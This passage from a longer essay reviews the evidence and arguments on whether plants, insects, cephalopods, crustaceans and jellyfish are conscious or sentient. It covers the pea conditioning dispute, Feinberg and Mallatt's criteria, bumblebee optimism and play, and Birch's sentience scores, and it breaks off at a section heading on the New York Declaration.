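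In a 2016 experiment, Efrat Dener and colleagues divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and the other with a varying supply. When the steady pot supplied enough for the plant's needs, the plant grew its roots there. When it didn't, the plant put more roots into the varying pot, as a gambler would take a riskier bet if the safe one couldn't pay enough.

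Segundo-Ortin and Calvo add that plants, like animals, send electrical pulses over long distances. The pulses travel through the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar. Plants also contain glutamate, GABA and other substances that carry signals between nerve cells in animals.

ten Cate (2023), in *Plant sentience*, objects that this reasoning infers a complicated process from a useful result. He gives the example of black-headed gulls, which carry empty eggshells out of the nest after their chicks hatch. The white insides of the shells attract predators, so removing them saves chicks. But when Niko Tinbergen studied the gulls in the 1960s, he didn't suppose that they foresaw the predators. He looked for the features of a shell, such as its colour, size and shape, that made a gull pick it up. In the same way, natural selection could favour pea roots that branch more in changeable soil whenever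 the plant is short of nutrients. The plant wouldn't have to weigh up the odds.

Tom Bennett, a plant biologist at the University of Leeds, is undecided about whether plants have something like cognition. But in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience* (2023), he objects that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo move from the existence of cognition to the claim that we can't rule out sentience. That seems right about much of their evidence. He also says that no amount of evidence for cognition in plants could be evidence of consciousness, which is too strong. If the facilitation hypothesis is true, certain kinds of learning would be evidence of consciousness, but the dodder and the pea roots don't show those kinds.

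### If every cell is conscious

The psychologist Arthur Reber and František Baluška, who also defends the argument from anaesthetics, propose that every living cell has some experience, a theory known as the cellular basis of consciousness. As Segundo-Ortin and Calvo explain it, Reber and Baluška reason that all organisms must respond to their surroundings to survive, and that an organism without feeling would be "an evolutionary dead-end". Consciousness would then be as old as life. They suggest that it depends on electrically excitable membranes, the cell's internal scaffolding and certain flexible proteins.

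The weak step in the argument is inferring that an organism feels because it responds. An organism that couldn't detect food or poison would die out, but it doesn't follow that it has to feel anything while detecting them. For example, electrical charge and calcium are enough to make a flytrap close on a fly.

Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, raise several other objections. Lineages often lose traits that their ancestors had, so even if the first cells were conscious, their descendants need not be. Also, brain damage can diminish a person's consciousness, while losing cells from the rest of the body doesn't. Reber could answer the second objection with his proposal that when nervous systems evolved, the body's other cells transferred some of their consciousness to them but each kept a small share. If so, the experiences lost with a piece of skin belonged to the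 skin cells, and the person wouldn't notice losing them. But it is hard to think of an observation that could count against this proposal, and Reber himself calls the framework speculative.

Even if the theory is right that every cell is conscious, a whole plant might not be. A crowd, also, isn't conscious just because the people in it are. Baluška suggests that a zone just behind the root tip brings the cells together, like a brain. Mallatt and colleagues reply that growth keeps pushing cells out of this zone. In a maize root, all the cells there are replaced about every 4.7 hours. A pattern can persist while its parts are replaced, as a queue does when people join and leave it, but nobody has shown that the root tip maintains the kind of pattern a brain would need. Not every proponent of plant consciousness relies on this claim. Calvo, for one, accepts that plants have no such command centre.

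### A plant that stops folding its leaves

*Mimosa* may protect itself from animals by folding its leaflets, but it then catches less light. In 2014 the biologist Monica Gagliano and her colleagues dropped 56 potted *Mimosa* plants about 15 cm onto a soft surface, 60 times in a session. The plants folded their leaflets at first, then began to leave them open as the harmless drops continued. Psychologists call this habituation. According to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, it lasted longer in plants grown in dim light, where losing light does more harm, and could last for up to 28 days.

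After dropping the plants, Gagliano's team shook them, and they folded their leaves again, so they were not too tired to respond. *Learning in Plants*, a 2016 review, describes an older experiment with the same logic, in which *Mimosa* stopped reacting to drops of water but still closed its leaflets when touched with a finger.

These checks rule out the possibility that the leaf was too exhausted to move. They are weaker evidence against a general loss of sensitivity, because a finger or a hard shake may be a stronger stimulus than the one the plant had stopped reacting to. But ordinary fatigue can hardly last a month, so the plant had probably changed in some longer-lasting way.

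Whatever that was, it is little evidence of consciousness. Habituation doesn't require learning a link between two events, and Mallatt and colleagues point out that even single cells can do it. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo would need evidence of a more demanding form of learning, which Gagliano tried to provide two years later.

### Peas in a maze

*Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) adapted Ivan Pavlov's method for pea seedlings. Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. For the seedlings, blue light replaced the food and the breeze from a small fan replaced the sound.

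Each of 45 seedlings grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and a light ran together for half an hour, and then the light stayed on alone for another half hour. The fan and light were always in the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and in opposite arms for others. The researchers kept moving the fan and light between the arms, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would be.

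By the fourth day the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed, and all 19 grew into the arm where the light had last appeared. They exposed the other 26 to the fan without the light, placing it so that a seedling that had learned the rule should grow into the opposite arm. Among these 26, 62 per cent of those trained with fan and light together grew into that arm, as did 69 per cent of those trained with them apart.

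That is 17 seedlings out of 26. Chance is a poor explanation for such a large difference from the undisturbed seedlings. But a breeze on the last day could have caused it without any learning, by disrupting growth towards the light so that the seedlings grew into either arm at random. In that case, 17 or more of 26 would go the "learned" way about once in every 12 experiments. So the first experiment shows that the fan had an effect, but only weakly suggests that the seedlings used it as a signal. A second experiment, with 83 seedlings, adds some support. Most of the seedlings trained and tested in their daytime again followed the fan, but those trained at other times did not.

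Kasey Markel, a plant biologist at the University of California, Davis, tried to repeat the result with many more plants. The table compares Gagliano's first experiment with the main part of Markel's study, *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020).

| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of pea | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |
| Seedlings counted | 45 | 203 |
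| Who judged the direction of growth | The experimenters | An observer who had no other part in the experiment |
| Seedlings left undisturbed on the last day | All grew towards the last light | Only a slight tendency to do so |
| Seedlings given the fan | 17 of 26 grew as the training predicted | No significant difference from undisturbed seedlings |

Markel had to exclude about 40 per cent of the plants, because they had reached the fork too early or too late.

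The fourth row matters most. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, reply that Markel's light didn't work as a stimulus, so the plants couldn't learn to associate the fan with it. Similarly, a dog can't be taught to salivate at a bell using food that doesn't make it salivate. They suspect that Markel's mazes stood so close together that stray light from one reached another.

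Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, concedes that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect and that the closer spacing let in more background light. But Markel thinks Gagliano's result is the surprising one. In her experiment, a single hour of light determined which way every undisturbed seedling grew many hours later, even though earlier sessions had lit the opposite arm. *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after an hour of light. The light in the maze also came mostly from above, which should make any bending slower and weaker.

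Markel's experiment casts doubt on the original result, because the method depends on a perfect response to light that Markel could not obtain despite a careful attempt. But it doesn't clearly refute the result, since it failed to reproduce the conditions that learning would require.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2018, Vít Latzel and Zuzana Münzbergová tried to teach wild strawberries to expect nutrients in either light or shade. Plants trained in the light later put more growth, by weight, into lit patches, but did not send more offshoots there. Mallatt and colleagues complain that Latzel and Münzbergová treated such mixed results as a success.

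Segundo-Ortin and Calvo said in 2021 that their laboratory intended to repeat the pea experiment, but no repeat seems to have been published. The 2025 study *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* paired ultrasound with drought in a single training period, and reports that five days later one of the stimuli alone produced the pattern of gene activity typical of the other. The study measured genes rather than behaviour, and in a different species, so it can't show whether Gagliano's peas learned. A first stress can also make a plant more reactive to almost anything that follows, so the most informative comparison would be with plants that had received both stimuli far apart in time.

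Reviewers interpret this evidence very differently. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* (2024) presents the pea result as a demonstration of associative learning. In 2023, Baciadonna, Macri and Giurfa, who study learning in bees, reviewed the reports of associative learning in plants and found that they either lacked essential controls or failed to replicate. Their assessment fits the pea dispute better.

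Even if Gagliano's peas did learn, this was delay conditioning, because the fan was still blowing when the light came on. People can learn such associations without noticing them. Mallatt and colleagues make a similar point with spinal cords. Robin Joynes and James Grau gave rats with severed cords a mild shock to the leg just before a shock to the tail that made the tail less sensitive to heat. After training, the leg shock alone made the tail less sensitive. Similar learning in a pea would be remarkable for a plant, but it would be no better evidence of consciousness than learning in a severed cord.

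### Plant signals and nerve signals

Mallatt and colleagues think that electrical signals in plants differ in important ways from those in animals. The pulses that follow a touch differ from the signals that follow a wound, so the table lists them separately.

| Signal | Speed in metres per second | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Action potential in plants | 0.04 to 0.6 | Usually a long recovery time between pulses |
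| Wound signal in plants | About 0.001 | Lasts over five minutes, fades with distance, and can recur only after ten minutes to several hours |
| Action potential in animals | 0.5 to 100 | Rapid trains of pulses, which carry information in their timing |
| Slow damage signals in human nerves | 0.5 to 2 | Also trains of pulses |

A wound signal would take nearly two minutes to travel 10 cm along a stem, while the slowest human damage signal would cover the same distance in a fifth of a second.

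The critics also argue that electrical signals serve a different function in plants than in animals. A plant action potential makes the cell lose potassium and chloride, and water follows. Plants use this to open and close the pores in their leaves and to move. An animal's action potential doesn't change the cell's water balance, which suggests that it evolved to carry messages.

The slowness of plant signals is by itself a weak objection to plant consciousness. The fastest plant pulses overlap with the slowest animal ones, and it isn't obvious why an experience couldn't unfold over minutes. A signal that has one function could also have another. The stronger objection is that the signals can carry little information. A wound signal is a single long wave of unpredictable size, and the plant must wait at least ten minutes before sending another, so it has few ways to represent where it is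 wounded or how badly.

Mallatt and colleagues put most weight on feedback. In the brains of people and other mammals, signals pass back and forth between regions, and many theories tie consciousness to this exchange. Researchers have recorded signals going outward through a plant, but none coming back in response. Pedro Mediano and colleagues, who want to apply integrated information theory to plants, also say that a conscious plant would need feedback loops, and they hope to find them in the cross-linked strands of the phloem. The critics answer that young seedlings lack these cross-links, yet bend, circle and search much as older plants do. So even if the cross-links carry feedback, consciousness that depends on it could hardly explain how seedlings behave.

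### Following a trail and planning a route

Proponents often say that plants anticipate the future. Mallatt and colleagues answer that a root growing towards water, or a vine towards a support, is following a trail that is present all along. They count behaviour as anticipation only if the organism finds its goal after the trail has gone.

Their model is an experiment on spartaeine spiders, a group of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put each one on top of a tall cylinder, from which it could see two perches, with prey on only one. To reach either perch, it had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two winding routes made of poles. Clear plastic sealed in any smell. The apparatus was new to the spiders, but they usually took the correct route two to four times as often as the wrong one, so they must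 have kept some record of where to go.

Plants can sometimes orient themselves without a trail to follow. At night, the leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turn to face the place where the sun will rise, and they can keep doing so for several days without the sun to track. But an internal clock and a stored direction would be enough to explain this, and the leaf only repeats what it did before, whereas the spider worked out a route it had never taken.

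Another of the proponents' examples fits the critics' account well. Young pea plants put more roots into soil where nutrients are increasing than into soil where they are steady, even if the steady soil is still richer. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo count this as anticipation, but the roots could equally be responding to the rate of change over time, which doesn't require any idea of what comes next.

Mallatt and colleagues go further and call the spider's behaviour conscious. Planning a route shows that the animal represents places it can't currently see. A test for consciousness is supposed to determine whether such a representation has to come with experience.

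### Two criteria and whether they are fair

Jon Mallatt and the psychiatrist Todd Feinberg have proposed their own test for which organisms are conscious. It has two parts:

- **Feelings of good and bad.** The organism can learn a brand-new behaviour, using its whole body, from reward or punishment. A rat that learns to walk to a lever and press it for food qualifies. A severed spinal cord that learns to hold up a leg does not.
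- **Experience of the surroundings.** The organism builds detailed maps of its environment and its own body, from several senses.

By their count, all vertebrates, all arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives meet both criteria, and nothing else does. By these criteria, the electric fish and the honeybee are conscious and the flytrap isn't.

The phrase "whole body" does seem to favour animals unfairly, since a rooted plant can't walk anywhere, but the idea behind it can be restated for a plant. Suppose an experimenter fed a climbing vine only when it coiled in the direction opposite to its usual one. If the vine learned to reverse its coiling, and later learned to switch back when the experimenter fed it only for coiling the usual way, it would have acquired a new behaviour because of its consequences, which is what the criterion is meant to test. Mallatt and colleagues say that nobody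 has found even the spinal cord's limited version of this learning in plants. The second criterion doesn't mention neurons, so a plant that contained a map would meet it. Some proponents think that plants do contain maps, but they have offered no evidence.

A better objection is that Feinberg and Mallatt also treat a creature's failure to learn from reward as a reason to say that it feels nothing. Such learning may be a good sign of feeling, but someone who could no longer learn any new behaviour might still be in pain.

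The criterion about maps, by contrast, may be too permissive. The midbrain holds a map of the visual field and is intact in people with blindsight, so on the usual view of that condition, a map alone isn't enough for conscious sight.

Feinberg and Mallatt find it encouraging that the same animals meet two separate criteria. This would be more encouraging if the criteria were independent, but large, complicated brains are good at both. Much the same animals would therefore probably meet both criteria even if neither had anything to do with experience.

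### Who has to prove what

In 2023, the journal *Animal Sentience* published *Plant sentience?* by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, along with 30 commentaries and a reply. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argued that people leave plants out of the debate about sentience because they wrongly think plant behaviour is rigid and underestimate plant electrical signals. They asked for research on plants as rigorous as the research on animals.

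Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues welcomed the article as less speculative than earlier ones, but said it didn't accept the full burden of proof for an extraordinary claim. They also said it presented a false choice between hardwired and felt behaviour. This second criticism is more useful, because a plant's growth can depend on its history, its neighbours and its nitrogen supply, and so be far from hardwired, without the plant feeling anything. The same five scientists, listed as Robinson, Blatt and colleagues, separately attacked the comparison with nervous systems. At the other extreme, Tilo Henning and Moritz Mittelbach proposed taking plant sentience as the default assumption, for others to disprove.

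Calvo and Segundo-Ortin responded by warning against double standards. Two other commentators, Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin, had already objected that researchers accept behaviour as a sign of experience in other animals but reject the same behaviour as a sign of it in plants. Calvo and Segundo-Ortin also grant that a plant could have cognition without being sentient, and that if plants do feel anything, it need not be on a par with what animals feel. These are large concessions, because proponents then need a kind of evidence that most of their examples don't provide.

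Birch argued that it is the proponents of plant consciousness who apply a double standard. Animals also develop differently depending on their surroundings, and biologists loosely call this making "choices", but nobody counts it as evidence that an embryo is sentient. If the same rule is applied to plants, many of the proponents' examples no longer count as evidence. Octopuses, by contrast, have passed tests for pain that researchers first designed for mammals.

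The record of the earlier tests mostly supports Birch. Researchers who doubt that a flytrap feels anything have also dismissed similar feats in amoebae and in two animal cases, nematodes and the severed spinal cords of rats. People start with a higher prior expectation of consciousness in an insect than in a pea, because an insect shares more ancestry with us, and that expectation can be defended or attacked. But if a plant showed the full cluster of abilities that Birch looks for in bees and people refused to count it, that would be a double standard.

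"Burden of proof" also conflates two decisions: what to believe about plants and whether to do more research. Evidence should change our beliefs only to the extent that it is more likely if plants are conscious than if they aren't, and the evidence from dodder and drooping *Mimosa* is hardly more likely if they are. Deciding to spend a few months repeating the pea experiment requires much less evidence. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's request for research is therefore reasonable, even though their evidence gives almost no reason to change one's mind about plants.

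### What more experiments on plants could settle

The two sides in the debate over plant consciousness disagree about what consciousness requires, and no result with peas can settle that. If several laboratories repeated the pea experiment and it worked every time, botanists would have to accept that plants can learn by association. But Mallatt and colleagues would not change their view, because they have said that this kind of learning is irrelevant to consciousness, and Markel also writes that learning doesn't imply experience. Reber and Baluška think that bacteria are conscious, so they would not change their view even if the experiment failed every time.

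Other questions are about plants themselves, and experiments could answer them: whether plants can learn by association, whether their electrical signals form loops, and whether they have anything like a map. These questions matter most to people in the middle, who have some idea of which abilities go with consciousness and want to know whether plants have them. *A critical review of plant sentience* takes this position. It recommends testing plants for Birch's cluster of abilities, and says that because nobody has yet run these tests, there is no evidence that plants are sentient.

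Recent writers have tended to remain fascinated by plants but no longer claim that they have experiences. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, allows plants a minimal form of cognition when they combine several signals, select among possible responses and use information from the past, but says explicitly that this kind is not conscious. In the Center for the Study of World Religions' *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors* (2025), Ernesto Gianoli likens plant scientists who use animal comparisons to the European explorers who saw the animals of the Americas as inferior versions of the ones at home. On this view, asking whether a vine "decides" may keep researchers from looking at what it does.

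A few commentators think the inquiry is hopeless. Gutfreund holds that the scientific method can't resolve which organisms are sentient, and that plants expose a weakness in the science of animal consciousness in general. Bennett agrees that we could never know whether a plant is sentient. Their objection would count against the experiments on monkeys and bees as much as those on peas, so a person who used it only against plants would be applying the double standard that Calvo and Segundo-Ortin complain of.

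## What comparison with other animals adds

If a pea seedling and a bee passed the same learning test, most people would take the bee's success as stronger evidence of consciousness. They could defend this by pointing out that bees and people inherited neurons from a distant common ancestor. The strength of that defence depends on what else the two lineages inherited from that ancestor and what each evolved separately.

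### What relatives inherit

Palaeontologists think dinosaurs had four-chambered hearts, although hearts rarely fossilise. Birds and crocodiles both have such hearts, and their last common ancestor was also an ancestor of the dinosaurs. It is simpler to suppose that this ancestor already had a four-chambered heart than that birds and crocodiles each evolved one separately.

The same reasoning can apply to consciousness. Suppose mammals and birds both inherited it from their last common ancestor, which lived over 300 million years ago. Lizards and turtles also descend from that ancestor, so they would probably be conscious too. If mammals and birds instead evolved consciousness separately, we couldn't infer from them whether lizards and turtles are conscious.

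This argument is weaker for the electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii*, because its ancestors separated from ours about 430 million years ago, and consciousness might have evolved after that. But the fish inherited the same basic brain plan as mammals, including the midbrain, where it processes some of its electric signals. Someone who denies that the fish is conscious has to name something that our ancestors evolved after the split, and most sceptics name the cortex.

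The bee's ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago, and biologists disagree about whether the common ancestor had much of a brain. A sceptic about bees can therefore name almost any part of the human brain as the one consciousness requires. The fish is an easier case because its brain shares an origin with ours, while the bee's brain mostly evolved separately. This is true even though we lack the fish's electric sense and, like the bee, can see and smell.

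Related species can share a brain structure without sharing its function. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, point out that chimpanzees have the two brain areas that people use to produce and understand speech, yet don't talk. With close relatives, though, researchers can check whether a shared structure does the same job. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe experiments that show a face to one eye and a house to the other. People report seeing the face and the house alternately. Monkeys trained to hold down a button whenever they see a face keep pressing and releasing it, and their brain activity changes in a similar way to a person's. Researchers couldn't make such a close comparison with a bee, because it has no matching brain areas to record from.

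Bees have neurons, as we do, but that alone is weak evidence that they are conscious. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and people born without a cerebellum are still conscious. So a creature could have billions of neurons connected in a way that contributes little to experience.

### Evolving the same ability twice

Distant relatives sometimes evolve the same ability separately, as African and South American fish did with their electric senses. Biologists know this happened twice because they can test each fish for the ability. They can't trace the origins of consciousness this way without first knowing which animals have it. Fitch and colleagues conclude that nobody can study its separate origins rigorously without a well-defined account of what consciousness does.

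The last common ancestor of plants and animals was a single-celled organism that lived well over a billion years ago. If both a flytrap and a bee are conscious, then either consciousness evolved at least twice, or that ancestor already had it or some basis for it.

If consciousness began in the single-celled ancestor of plants and animals, its other descendants, including mushrooms and the soil amoebae that solve mazes, either are conscious too or had ancestors that lost the trait. Separate origins in plants and animals would avoid this problem, and they are not absurd, since large bodies also evolved separately in the two groups. But then a plant's kinship with animals would be no evidence that it is conscious. Proponents of plant consciousness would need to show that plants do something for which consciousness is useful.

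### Optimistic bees

Chittka and colleagues argue that several lines of evidence together make it increasingly probable that insects are conscious, though they don't claim to have proved it. In one of their main examples, bumblebees learned that a blue target marked a drop of sugar water and a green one did not. The experimenters then showed them a turquoise target, halfway between the two. The bees hesitated before approaching it, longer than they did with blue but not as long as with green.

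Just before the test, some bees were given an unexpected sugar drop of 5 microlitres, about a tenth the size of an ordinary drop of water. These bees approached the turquoise target sooner, as if they expected more from it. The effect disappeared when the experimenters blocked dopamine, a chemical that is also important for reward in people. In a related experiment, researchers shook honeybees for a minute, as a badger might when raiding a hive, and the bees became less likely to respond to an ambiguous smell.

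Critics suggest that the sugar may have made the bumblebees more motivated. A 2024 study tried to separate this explanation from a change in what the bees expected, and found that the change in expectation fitted the results better. This is a stronger reply than the one Chittka and colleagues give, which is that motivation is a mental state too. Calling a behaviour motivated doesn't establish that, since hunger makes a nematode more willing to cross a barrier to reach food, and "motivation" is a reasonable word for that as well.

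The presence of dopamine is weaker evidence of consciousness than it seems, since nematodes use dopamine and banana skins contain it. Sharing a molecule with people is little evidence unless the molecule also plays a similar part in a similar process.

The second example is play. In 2022 Hiruni Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bumblebees access to small wooden balls beside the path to their food. The bees got nothing for rolling the balls, but some rolled them repeatedly, one of them 117 times. Young bees rolled them more than older ones, as young mammals play more than adults. Andrews, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Background to the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, add that the bees rolled balls more when they were relaxed, and that the movements differed from those they use for foraging or mating. A search for food does not easily explain this, since bees give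 up on an empty flower after a few visits. But evolution could have made ball-rolling rewarding because it trains a young bee's muscles, and a reward in this sense only has to make an animal repeat what it did.

In the third experiment, honeybees received sugar for a correct choice between pictures and bitter quinine for a mistake, and could leave without choosing. They left more often when the pictures were hard to tell apart, which improved their success rate on the trials they attempted. They did the same in a new task. The bees may have sensed their own uncertainty, but Chittka and colleagues accept the usual objection to such tests, that the bees may only have learned to avoid certain kinds of picture.

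The most promising experiment would test whether insects respond to a break in a longer pattern, which nobody seems to have done. If people hear the tones CCCA several times and then CCCC, the last tone is the same as the ones just before it but breaks the longer pattern. The brain's response to this break seems to depend on awareness, whereas its response to a single odd tone occurs even in unconscious people. Researchers have found the simpler response in fruit flies, using flashes of light that suddenly change colour. If bees responded to a break in the longer pattern, they would be doing something that seems to need awareness in people.

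Much of this evidence comes from different insects. Bumblebees rolled the balls, honeybees declined the difficult choices, and flies saw the flashes. Combining the results assumes that what is true of one insect is true of the others. This is reasonable for two kinds of bee but less so for bees and flies, whose ancestors separated over 300 million years ago. Chittka and colleagues would prefer all the tests to be done on one species.

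### Able but without experience

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that bees feel anything. Hakwan Lau makes the general case for such doubt in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, published in The Transmitter, citing blindsight and the learning that even decapitated insects show. If flexible behaviour can occur without experience, observing it in an animal doesn't tell us whether the animal is having an experience.

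Chittka and colleagues discuss a case that supports Lau. After repeated shocks that they can't escape, many animals stop trying to get away even when escape becomes possible. Cockroaches without heads do this too, though it looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues note that antidepressants reduce the effect in some intact insects, and they doubt that the drugs would help an animal whose body is cut off from its brain. Researchers could test this on headless cockroaches. If the drugs helped them too, this evidence for emotion in insects would be very weak.

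Chittka and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that a robot could do the same things. They argue that a machine that recognises faces doesn't show how people do it, let alone whether people do it without experience. They also argue that if insects can learn, pay attention and avoid danger without consciousness, it is hard to explain why people would need it to do the same. This is less convincing, because consciousness might be one of several ways to do these things, just as feathered wings are one of several ways to fly.

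Lau's cases show that clever behaviour doesn't prove consciousness, but it could still be evidence, since blindsight is much poorer than ordinary sight. The bee experiments would be stronger evidence if researchers had shown that people do worse at the same tasks without awareness. Nobody seems to have shown this for judging a turquoise target or rolling a ball.

### What a moving body has to work out

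Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that part of the insect brain does the same job as the vertebrate midbrain. In *Phenomenal interface theory*, Klein and Barron (2025) try to say what that job is in terms general enough to cover both kinds of brain.

They start with the decisions a foraging bee has to make. She must choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, save enough energy to get home, and allow for gusts of wind that push her off course. A fixed order of priorities would be too rigid, and it may not help to add everything up into a single score either. To see why, suppose that the colony urgently needs at least 3 units each of nectar and pollen from her next trip, and that she has three options:

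| Trip | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| To the clover | 10 | 0 |
| To the poppies | 0 | 10 |
| To the mixed hedge | 4 | 4 |

Only the hedge will do, but if nectar and pollen count equally, it scores 4 on average, while the clover and the poppies each score 5. Giving nectar more weight raises the clover's score and giving pollen more weight raises the poppies', but the hedge stays at 4. The hedge never comes first under any such weighting, so the bee has to keep the two values separate until she decides.

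Klein and Barron propose that the brain combines what an animal senses, how it is moving, what its body needs and what it has learned is good or bad. The brain converts these into a common form, the "phenomenal interface", and produces a list of possible actions with the separate benefits and drawbacks of each. Another process then chooses between them. In insects, they think two brain regions do this together. The central complex corrects for the insect's own movement and keeps it on course, and the mushroom bodies learn which things are good or bad. Hunger changes the result, so the smell of food may attract a hungry fly but not a fed one.

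An animal with such an interface represents the world from its own position, with some things already attractive and others threatening. Klein and Barron think this is also the basic structure of experience. An unfamiliar sense would change what goes into the interface, but not whether the animal has one. On their theory, the electric sense of *Gnathonemus* can therefore help us work out what its experience would be like, but not whether it has any.

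The theory isn't independent evidence that bees are conscious, because Klein and Barron assume that activity in structures of this kind is enough for consciousness. They compare themselves to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how the positions of genes on chromosomes affect inheritance without knowing how chromosomes carry it. But Morgan could check his work by breeding flies and counting the offspring with each trait, and researchers have no comparable way to count experiences.

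Klein and Barron also say that nobody yet knows exactly how the interface converts its inputs. This makes it hard to tell which creatures have one. They exclude pea plants and slime moulds, and probably the nematode, whose drives seem to operate in parallel and inhibit one another without being converted into a common form. These exclusions are plausible, but they could change as more is learned about how the interface works.

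A first test would be to disable the central complex or the mushroom bodies in an insect. If the theory is right about the computation, the insect should lose the ability to make choices like the one in the table while still approaching food and avoiding harm. This result would not show that the computation is related to consciousness. To test that, researchers would have to study people and check that things the people don't consciously perceive never get through the interface.

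An experiment from 2007 suggests that this could count against the theory. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues flashed a picture of a pound or a penny, the sum that people could win by squeezing a handgrip. People squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture was too brief for them to say which coin it was. So the brain can attach a value to something unseen and act on it. Klein and Barron could reply that a single prize doesn't require an interface, since there is only one value to consider. If unseen pictures also affected a choice between several competing goals, the theory would have difficulty explaining it.

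### Octopuses, crabs and their relatives

Besides applying theories, researchers can compare distant animals by listing signs of sentience and checking how many each group shows. Birch, Browning and colleagues did this for octopuses, crabs and their relatives in *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2021), using more than 300 studies. They later published the octopus and crab halves separately, and updated the one on octopuses.

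They use eight criteria, mostly to do with pain, so they are looking for sentience rather than consciousness in general. Four are about the nervous system:

- The animal has nerve endings that detect damage.
- It has brain regions that combine information from several senses.
- The two are connected.
- Painkillers or similar chemicals change how it responds to harm.

The other four are about behaviour:

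- It weighs harm against reward.
- It tends or guards a wound.
- It learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation.
- It seeks out pain relief when injured.

The scores in the table come from *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues) and *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022).

| Group | Criteria met, out of 8 |
|---|---|
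| Octopuses | 7 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 |
| Squid | 4 |
| Nautiluses | 1 |
| True crabs | 5 |
| Hermit crabs and their close relatives | 3 |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 |

These scores reflect how much evidence there is for sentience in each group, not how sentient the group is. When a group didn't meet a criterion, it was always because positive evidence was lacking, never because Schnell and colleagues had enough evidence to be confident that the group failed it. Far more people study octopuses than nautiluses. Hermit crabs score only 3, even though they were the subjects of the best-known experiments on weighing harm against reward.

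The octopus's seventh point is less secure than the others. In 2021 Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acid and kept them in the chamber they had preferred, which they then avoided. When she gave them a local anaesthetic in another chamber, they came to prefer that one. They seem to have learned where to find relief. But no octopus received acid followed by a harmless injection of salt water, so we can't tell whether they preferred the second chamber because of the anaesthetic or only because it wasn't where the acid had hurt them.

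Shared descent can supply some of the missing evidence. Few researchers have tested learning in squid, but Schnell and colleagues have high confidence that squid can learn by association, partly because octopuses and cuttlefish both can. Cuttlefish are more closely related to squid than to octopuses, so the last common ancestor of octopuses and cuttlefish was an ancestor of squid too. This is the same argument as the one about dinosaur hearts.

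It doesn't extend to nautiluses, whose ancestors branched off earlier. They also lack the brain lobe that octopuses and cuttlefish use for learning. Yet in one experiment nautiluses seemed to learn that a half-second flash of blue light meant food, and they still stretched out their tentacles at the flash 12 hours later. Some of the results were borderline, so the experiment needs repeating. If the finding is confirmed, judging nautiluses by their missing lobe would underestimate their ability to learn.

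### A jellyfish that learns

Crump and colleagues wanted criteria that animals without a central nervous system, such as jellyfish, couldn't meet, because they presumed that these animals aren't sentient. A year later, Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues reported that a jellyfish could learn by association.

The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is the size of a fingernail and lives among mangrove roots, which it has to avoid hitting. Four small clusters of nerve cells, each with six eyes, hang from its bell, and it has no central brain. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), about a thousand nerve cells are enough for the jellyfish to learn.

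Researchers put jellyfish in a round tank with faint grey and white stripes on the wall. To a jellyfish, a faint stripe looks like a distant root, so at first they swam into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes, they were hitting it about half as often and keeping about 50 per cent further away. Jellyfish in a plain grey tank, with no stripes to see, didn't improve.

The researchers then removed the clusters and tested them alone. They showed a cluster moving grey bars while giving it weak electrical pulses in place of the bump. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that after five training sessions the cluster began responding to the bars as it would to an obstacle, and that it didn't learn if the bars and pulses came at separate times. This means the pulses hadn't simply made the cluster more sensitive to everything. The biologist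 Björn Brembs, quoted in Science News Explores' *These jellyfish can learn without brains*, cautioned that the team had tested only a small number of animals.

The result surprised people because earlier attempts had mostly failed. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* mentions only one success among jellyfish and their relatives, a sea anemone that learned to pull in its tentacles when a light predicted a shock. Nobody had been able to repeat that finding.

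If the jellyfish result is right, an animal can learn to avoid harm without a brain, so the fact that bees and people both learn to do so is weaker evidence that bees are conscious than it used to seem. The ancestors of jellyfish separated from ours before the ancestors of bees did. If all three inherited this ability, it is older than brains, and an animal could have it without anything else that bees and people share. If jellyfish evolved it separately, it can't be very hard to evolve.

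Someone could instead conclude that the jellyfish is sentient. It arguably meets the learning criterion, since it learned a new way to avoid a harmful bump. Or one could make the criterion stricter, for example by requiring learning across a gap in time, which Schnell and colleagues give more weight. But nobody should make it stricter only because a jellyfish met it, since that would use the list to confirm what its authors already believed about jellyfish.

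### What the New York Declaration claims

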